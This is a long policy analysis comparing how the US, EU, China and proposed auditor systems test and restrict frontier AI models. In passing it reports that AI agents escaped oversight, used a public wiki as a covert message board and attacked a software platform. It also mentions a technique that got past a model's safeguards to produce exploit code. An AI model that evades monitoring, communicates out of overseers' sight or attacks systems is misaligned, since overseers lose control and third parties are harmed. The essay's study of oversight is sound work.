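Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick relied on. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries will obtain an item. Lutnick wrote that officials feared use by military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries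 of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The legal basis was weak in at least two places. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic. The letter also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's powers to remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department did not already have them.

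Commerce could answer that a foreign company can learn a great deal from a model without having its weights. In distillation, the company sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this argument. Export rules already allow companies to give foreign nationals in the United States compiled software, which a skilled person can sometimes turn back into source code. If that possibility does not make sharing compiled software an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make using a model an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

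According to the company source, the government tested and approved the model, then changed its mind after a report from Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and also sells AI services. The government's own testing did not lead to the order. The earlier tests may still have been sound, since testers can try only some of the ways around a safeguard, and new information is a good reason to look at a model again. But officials told Anthropic to withdraw the models the day after Jassy raised the problem, which left little time to check how serious it was.

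Anthropic published the results of its own checks in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's method had led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was disproportionate, and more than 40 security specialists signed a letter against the restrictions.

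Testing played a larger part in bringing the models back. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If that judgment included the old safeguards, it weakens the case for the original order. But this is the company's summary of a government test, like the single sentence about joint testing that accompanied the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

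On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for its own foreign employees and for organisations on an approved list that he could change "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later, he lifted the controls on both models. Fortune (2026) had reported that it was unclear what Anthropic needed to do to satisfy the government. The new filter was only part of what was needed. Lutnick's final letter also noted that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. According to Thomas and colleagues, he reserved the right to require a licence again if the company broke its commitments.

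### The request to limit GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

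On 26 June, OpenAI announced a limited release at the government's request, which it described as a short-term step towards wider availability in the following weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach.

Neither OpenAI's announcement nor press accounts of the request named a law that required the company to comply, so compliance seems to have been voluntary. Trump's order could not have compelled OpenAI to comply, and the agencies had not yet finished the framework.

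Officials had already seen demonstrations of the model's abilities. A source told Axios that they stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capabilities and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Lutnick also wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it. Testing was therefore more central here than in Anthropic's case, but its role was still unusual because the government asked for the restriction while it was still working out how to test models of that kind, not in response to a failed test. Nobody had published a result that OpenAI would need to achieve.

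### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026, leaders of AI companies signed an accord with Trump, who has called it "morally binding". Supporters of voluntary oversight can cite it as a way to get companies to accept outside checks without a law. The following month, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy.

The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the Force, so intelligence officials again have a leading role. The charter it adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force commissioned a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and the control of models. These go beyond the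 cyber abilities in Trump's June order. The Force is also building a system for companies to warn the government early of breaches and jailbreaks.

The members did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting, but the Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, inadequate fixes or a failure to take responsibility. The leaders did not say what would happen to a company that ignored the warning.

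On 3 December, officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on dates. According to a White House statement reported by CNA, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. By then, the companies will also announce how they plan to introduce internal controls, including checks that models do not get into digital systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

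These dates make the accord more specific, but the auditors may start a month before the companies have minimum standards for them to apply. The companies will also choose and pay the auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient, as supporters of government testing complain. A private firm with good access might still find problems that a brief NSA review would miss, particularly in how a company runs its internal controls. The White House's summary did not mention publishing the auditors' reports.

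### Whether a developer can refuse

The review is formally voluntary. A company that stays out of the framework breaks no law, and no official has announced a penalty for declining a test. OpenAI was already working with the administration on GPT-5.6 before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of the same treatment cannot fully explain its cooperation.

The Anthropic case makes refusal look riskier. Officials complained to Axios that the company had failed to "honor" Trump's order, although the order was voluntary. When Anthropic released its models on 9 June, the agencies still had more than seven weeks to design the framework, so the company had no process to follow yet. Anthropic later promised to give officials early access and to provide staff and computing power for government tests. These promises were voluntary only in a limited sense, because Anthropic announced them on the day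 Lutnick lifted the controls, and in his letter he left open the possibility of new ones.

It is unclear how much of this pressure came from security concerns alone. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. There is no proof that the dispute influenced Lutnick, but he acted without published criteria, so outsiders have no good way to check whether he would have treated another company the same way.

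Anthropic's models were still unavailable to most users when the White House approached OpenAI. Altman could see what might happen if he refused, even without a threat, and his memo suggests he would have preferred a different kind of release. VandeHei reports that the administration has since "rejected or pulled back several models" and likens the NSA's work to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models or explain how officials stopped them, so his report is weaker evidence than the two June cases. He also reports that the administration asked companies to pause their encryption research and that it is unclear whether all of them did. If some continued without consequences, companies can still refuse some requests.

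The review therefore seems voluntary only for companies whose models do not worry officials. A company with a model as capable as Mythos risks losing its customers overnight if it refuses. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Ropes & Gray had warned in June that widely used voluntary schemes often become expected standards. This usually takes years, but here officials were treating cooperation as an obligation within two weeks.

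Delays under the voluntary system weaken the argument that avoiding licences lets American companies release models quickly. Fable was unavailable for 19 days, and OpenAI hoped to wait only a couple of weeks before releasing GPT-5.6 more widely. A licensing system might well take longer and would apply to more models. But a company could plan around a published deadline, and it could appeal if an official missed the deadline or ignored the criteria. Under the voluntary system, Anthropic thought it had permission to release Fable, but the model became unavailable three days later.

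When Anthropic shut the models down, it argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a law with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Sacks has reason to be suspicious when one of the largest developers asks for regulation, since it could probably afford to comply more easily than its smaller rivals. But the administration's approach has the same problem, because the administration briefed invited companies on rules that others could not read and helps decide which organisations get the most capable models first.

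## The case for a regulator with legal powers to inspect

AISI and CAISI can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Supporters of a regulator object that this lets the developer choose what examiners see and end the examination at any time. They want the law to require developers to provide access to the model, answer questions truthfully, and correct any problems found.

An examiner who has only some of these powers is in a weak position. If Tarn lets her test Tarn-3 but can withhold its logs, she may find that the model breaks into networks but never learn whether Tarn knew. If Tarn has to answer her questions but doesn't have to fix anything, her report is only advice. Supporters also argue that voluntary schemes put cooperative developers at a disadvantage, because the developer that gives officials the best access is the most likely to learn of problems and delay a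 release, while a rival that stays out carries on.

Legal powers restrict officials as well. When the US government took Mythos and Fable offline, Anthropic could not check the decision against any published criteria. A regulator normally has to cite the law it is using, give its reasons and defend them in court. The European Union has gone furthest in writing such powers for frontier models. China instead checks services before they reach the public.

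### Which models carry "systemic risk"

The EU AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The definition covers risks that come from a model's high-impact capabilities, can spread widely, and could significantly affect the EU market through the model's reach or through harm to health, security, fundamental rights or society (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*). The Commission's list of these risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation (as reported in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

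Nobody could apply that definition quickly to a new model, so the Act adds a presumption based on computing power. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters (its learned numbers) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. If Tarn-3 has 100 billion parameters and Tarn trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is just above the threshold.

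Tarn must then notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. The second condition matters more because, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains, training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the computing power in advance. Tarn could probably do the multiplication above before training began, so the Commission should hear about Tarn-3 long before its release.

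A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not create a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the factors the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data. These exceptions are necessary because computing power is a poor measure of danger. As training methods improve, a developer can get the same capabilities from fewer operations, so the Commission can also change the threshold.

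Once a model is in this class, its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Publishing the weights does not exempt a developer from these duties.

### How an evaluation would work

The AI Office normally begins by requesting documents. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the records that the Act requires a developer to keep and anything else it needs to judge compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if those documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

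Suppose the AI Office doubts Tarn's promise that Tarn-3 will not help anyone attack a hospital network. It can open an optional "structured dialogue", in which officials ask how Tarn tested the model and what safeguards it uses. If the answers do not resolve those doubts, the Commission can demand access to the model. The demand must state the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

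Article 92 mentions access through a programming interface, "further appropriate technical means" and source code. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, in force since 10 August 2026, is much more specific. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and alter the system's state while the model runs. It can ask for every level of access that the company's employees have. Tarn must not impose technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can specify how fast the model must respond.

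The Commission can also make Tarn switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. Otherwise, Tarn could learn the questions and train the model to answer them well. On paper, these powers give the Commission the kind of white-box access that AISI and CAISI have to negotiate for.

The demand concerns the model and does not by itself let officials into Tarn's offices. Officials have a separate power for products that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates such products.

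The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, through public procurement, or directly from its scientific panel. The regulation requires it to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI developer, and whether the expert had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months, but these ties don't automatically disqualify the expert. A strict ban might leave few candidates, since many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

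Before appointing an expert, the Commission must also assess how well that person or organisation protects information. Experts must keep business secrets and maintain their security measures throughout the appointment. Tarn can object to an expert, and the Commission can end an appointment if the expert loses independence or fails to protect Tarn's secrets.

The legal texts are less detailed about what happens after the tests. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation sets a pass mark, so the Commission would have to decide how many successful intrusions were too many. They also don't require the Commission to publish its findings.

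### Corrections and fines

If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask Tarn to reduce that risk. Article 93 also allows the Commission to ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, or to withdraw or recall the model. Tarn could avoid such a measure by offering its own, perhaps a stronger filter on requests about network intrusion. The Commission could accept the offer, make it legally binding and close the matter.

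Although the article uses the word "request", Article 101 allows a fine for refusing. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, withholds information or gives misleading answers, denies access to a model, or ignores a measure under Article 93. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

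The Commission must first send its preliminary findings to the company, which has at least 21 days to reply in writing. It must also give the company access to the case file, while protecting other people's secrets. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each formal step in its investigation restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years.

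In an emergency, the Commission can act before any of this. The implementing regulation lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence suggests that the developer has broken the law. This power comes closest to what Lutnick did to Anthropic in June, but the Commission would need to identify a breach of the Act.

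### Alerts from scientists and tests by outsiders

The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel. The panel's tasks include warning the AI Office about systemic risks, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. Under Article 90, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. The AI Office may then demand documents or evaluate the model, but it does not have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer on its behalf. This gives scientists outside the civil service a formal way to start an inquiry, which they lack in Britain and the United States.

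Most testing by outsiders is supposed to happen without the Commission's direct involvement. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow until harmonised standards exist, calls for qualified independent evaluators to test signatories' systemic-risk models in addition to the company's own tests. A developer need not bring in outsiders if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as another model that has already gone through the full assessment, or if the developer searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

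Both exceptions rely heavily on the developer's judgment. Tarn would be the first to judge whether Tarn-3 was no more dangerous than Tarn-2, although checking this might be the best reason to bring in an outsider. The exception for a failed search depends on what "qualified" means, which the AI Office was still working out in the summer of 2026. Its *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the subject, planned for 15 July, less than three weeks before enforcement began.

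Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act itself, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). That reading goes further than the Act's text, which requires developers to evaluate their models and try to break their safeguards but does not expressly require outsiders to do this. The difference would matter most for a company such as Meta, which refused to sign the Code and must show by other means that it complies.

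### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

Developers have had to comply with these rules since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. In the meantime, the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with companies. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues the "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

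The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, which was a Saturday. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, gives the more plausible date of 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Article 91 requires developers to supply the information, and Article 101 allows fines if they do not, even though the requests were titled "Simple request for information".

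According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined the informal dialogues. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead says that the review of more than 30 companies concerned safety and security, and that it included Chinese firms.

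The summer's incidents then tested the duty to report. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when it had arrived (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The date matters because developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". On 11 September, researchers described an earlier attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a platform for sharing software. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI had filed no formal report about that attack, and the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before the duty applies.

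Virkkunen told reporters in November that companies had sent incident reports but that the Commission had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. A company cannot report what it does not know, even when the law requires it to report, which is an argument for inspecting its monitoring as well as its model.

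The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. ECO dates these questions to early November, while Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the office approached the companies in October. Both may be right, since KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports two requests to each company, with replies received on 24 November. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January. In early December, the Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

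The Commission has done less in public on testing. Regnier pointed out in September that it could recall models in extreme cases. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that it was still building secure facilities to test them at that time. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both, Cornelißen reports. He does not connect that access with Article 92, so the developers may have granted it voluntarily. If so, the EU's first known tests of these models since enforcement began depended on the developers' goodwill, which the Act was supposed to make unnecessary.

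The AI Office is also short of people. It had about 145 staff in the summer of 2026, but only about 35 worked in the unit for the most capable models, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gives 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* gives 37. These figures cover the whole unit, so the number who can test a model is presumably lower. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026, and EU pay scales make it hard to compete with AI companies for staff. It has since gained a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

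On 31 July, AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. If these were new posts, they could double the unit, but 38 is so close to the unit's existing size that the report may describe current staff. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Even 160 would be near the bottom of the "hundreds" that Stein and colleagues expect a public body to need.

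### China's check before launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require a public service that can influence opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The company tests its own service or hires somebody to do so, then submits the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which can run its own tests. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process.

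The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, sets out how to do the assessment. Unlike the EU's rules, it has numerical pass marks.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
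| Whether the model answers questions it should answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

A company cannot pass the third test by making its model refuse all sensitive questions. The test's questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, which a nervous developer might prefer its model not to discuss.

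The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, undermining national unity, and promoting terrorism or violence. The others are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. The question bank must include at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the rest.

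The pass marks are easy to apply but fairly crude. A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000. If a bank of 2,000 questions has only 20 on one of the less heavily tested risks, about ten will appear in the sample, and a model that fails them all loses one percentage point.

The tests also measure what a service tells its users far more than what a skilled user could get the model to do. Tarn-3 could pass all five and still be able to break into a hospital's network. China's system shows that a government can require checks before launch without halting the industry. But it is weak evidence that a regulator could test for dangerous capabilities as quickly, because asking a model a thousand questions takes much less time and skill than a serious attempt to get it to attack a network.

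### Objections and replies

The EU may use its powers too late. A developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a model, and the AI Office may still be reading documents when the first customers sign up. Supporters can reply that the duty to notify gives officials months of warning, so they can start a dialogue or demand documents before the launch. It is unclear, however, whether 36 people can use that time well. Recall is also of little use for an open-weight model.

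It is less clear that the Act covers models used only inside a company. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 also suggests that a model used purely for internal processes does not count as being on the market unless it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. Tarn could therefore argue that the AI Office has no authority to examine a version of Tarn-3 that only its own engineers use.

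Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that arise from development as well as from release and use. Bloomberg's sources expect the Commission to treat the summer's break-ins in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as possible failures of risk assessment during internal research. The argument for applying Article 55 to internal research is strongest when the company already sells the model or a closely related one. It is much less clear whether the article would cover a new model that a company never meant to release. The Chinese measures have a comparable gap, because they do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

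The Act applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and fines depend on worldwide turnover, so a company that wants European customers has a reason to cooperate. Some critics still doubt that the EU can inspect companies whose staff and computers are in California or Beijing. A company could keep its best model out of Europe, or its own government might intervene, as the Trump administration did when it blocked AISI's testing. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that the administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. The Act does not specify what happens if American law forbids a company to grant the access that European law requires.

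Critics also complain that the procedure is slow. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and by early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. In June, Lutnick had shut down two models in about a day. Defenders can fairly answer that he acted that quickly by leaving out reasons, evidence and a proper chance to reply, and that most of the EU's safeguards apply to fines. The Commission does not need to open proceedings before it demands documents, tests a model or asks for a correction, and it can order interim measures in an emergency. Much of the delay so far has come from its choice to begin by asking questions, and perhaps from a shortage of staff.

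## The case for private auditors licensed by the state

The European AI Office has broad powers but only about 36 people to use them on the most capable models. Supporters of licensed private auditors think most governments will have this problem, because AI developers can outbid the civil service for the few people who know how to test a frontier model. They want the state to set the required level of safety, private organisations to do the audits, and developers to pay for them.

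### How a regulatory market would work

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, use the term "regulatory markets" for a system in which the government licenses and supervises private auditors. Most current proposals call these auditors independent verification organisations (IVOs).

The case for licensing private auditors is that legislators understand frontier models less well than the companies building them, and that rules written in advance go out of date. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises this case fairly, though it criticises the usual form of the plan. The policy writer Dean Ball, who likens the arrangement to bank supervision, proposed one version, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned it into model legislation.

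Suppose the state decides that no model may give meaningful help with an attack on a hospital. Under an ordinary regulation, officials might also prescribe the test, perhaps a hundred simulated intrusions, and would have to rewrite the rule once that test became too easy. In a regulatory market, one IVO could run simulated intrusions while another looked inside Tarn-3 for signs of a hidden ability. Either could adopt a better method without waiting for a public consultation. Each could also pay its testers roughly what Tarn pays its engineers and pass the cost on to Tarn.

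Competition improves the tests only if developers want better ones, and Tarn may prefer a cheap test that is easy to pass. Fathom argues that the government can keep IVOs honest by revoking the licence of any whose audits prove unreliable in practice. That threat is weaker when bad audits take a long time to cause visible failures. An IVO could approve careless developers for years before one of them caused a catastrophe, and until then its record would look as good as a careful competitor's. The government would therefore have to check the IVOs' work directly, perhaps by repeating some of their tests, which would require some of the scarce specialists it had hoped to do without.

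### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as a model pursuing the wrong goal; theft of models or user data; and social effects, such as addiction to AI. This range is much wider than that of the NSA's review, which covers cyber abilities. The outside standards for each risk would be the law and the industry's best practice.

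Each audit report would state its place on their four-level scale of confidence, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor does | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | How that system performs, provided the company's information is accurate |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | How well the company manages its risks, with less taken on trust |
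| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | The same, with more confidence |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, using methods that hold up against deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, as the starting point for frontier AI generally, and they want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They judged the top two levels infeasible in January 2026, so every audit then possible depended to some extent on the company's honesty. At Tarn, an AAL-1 auditor might accept the company's list of 73 accounts that can copy the weights. At AAL-2, she might check the list against the access system herself. Only an AAL-4 auditor could rule out a hidden copy of the weights on an undisclosed server.

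The paper's rules on independence would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would stop a company from shopping around for a favourable auditor. People moving between AI companies and auditors would have to observe a waiting period. Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria. A company could correct factual errors in a draft but could not influence the conclusions. Its board and executives would get the full report, as would regulators in some cases. The public might see only a summary or a redacted version. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

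Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that could gain from a market in audits. They include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which test models, and UL Solutions, a product-testing company. The lead author, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI and founded an institute, AVERI, to promote such audits. Fortune (2026) reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million from funders including Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI risks. AVERI had also accepted donations from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, though not from executives. Because of these ties, the proposal's disclosure rules should apply to the people who wrote it. The ties are a poor reason to reject the proposal, since people who know how to audit AI will often have them.

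### California, Illinois and the federal bills

In spring 2026, Connecticut enacted a pilot under which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on AI auditors. Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored one of them, SB 813, called it a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments of AI safety risks, despite Connecticut's earlier pilot, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

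SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for becoming an IVO and the procedures for losing that status. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to hire an IVO. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses if the fee does not depend on the result. The law gives it no right of access, so it can examine only what the developer agrees to share. Each year, the IVO must send the agency and the legislature a report on its methods, funding and governance, but the report need not include its findings about particular companies.

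An earlier version of the bill offered developers a much bigger incentive. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Legislators dropped this presumption. Under the final law, an audit that met a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. The change is fairer to victims but gives Tarn less reason to volunteer, especially since a critical report might help whoever sues the company.

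From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to offer or carry out audits of the internal controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. The auditor gives its report to the company it examined. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. According to the legislative history in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. It also includes a more general ban on relationships that would impair their independence. An auditor could therefore finish Tarn's audit on Friday and apply to work there on Monday. The waiting periods proposed by Brundage and colleagues are meant to prevent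 this.

Illinois has gone further than California by making audits compulsory. Its SB 315 requires large developers to have one every year from 2028.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, first drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would have moved CAISI out of NIST, kept it in the Commerce Department and put it in charge of licensing IVOs. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that frontier companies would have needed a licensed auditor but could have ignored the auditor's recommendations.

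Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. It would make a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security responsible for licensing. The bill was still in House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) provides for an annual audit of large developers and a continuing assessment of the very largest. The financial thresholds in the table apply to the previous three years.

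| | California's two laws | FRONTIER Act: annual audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have one | Nobody has to hire an IVO | Developers with revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Developers with revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |
| Who picks the auditor | The developer | The developer | The developer, from the licensed IVOs |
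| What the auditor may see | What the developer agrees to show | All records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit | The same, for continuing monitoring as well |
| Who gets the report | The developer | The developer; officials and the public get a redacted copy | The developer and the Under Secretary, at the same time |
| What follows a failure | No liability merely for missing a standard; the audit may count in a lawsuit | Fines of up to $1 million a day if the developer has broken the law's rules | Recommended corrections; referral within 72 hours if catastrophe is imminent; similar fines for breaches |

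In one of the two federal examinations, the annual audit, the auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework. Because a developer could otherwise pass by promising little, the bill has the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for the frameworks. In the other, an IVO would have the harder job of judging whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. Both examinations would cover risks from models that a developer uses only internally, which the EU's rules may not always cover.

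Under the bill, a model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is the risk that it contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Suppose an IVO estimates that a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 3%, the expected damage is $30 billion and the model fails. Nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance of an unprecedented disaster from a 3% chance, so this standard leaves a private firm much of the choice of outcome that the state is supposed to make in a regulatory market.

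An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This defence protects auditors from being punished for a developer's inaction. It also gives cautious auditors a reason to list every weakness they can think of, so that they are covered if something later goes wrong.

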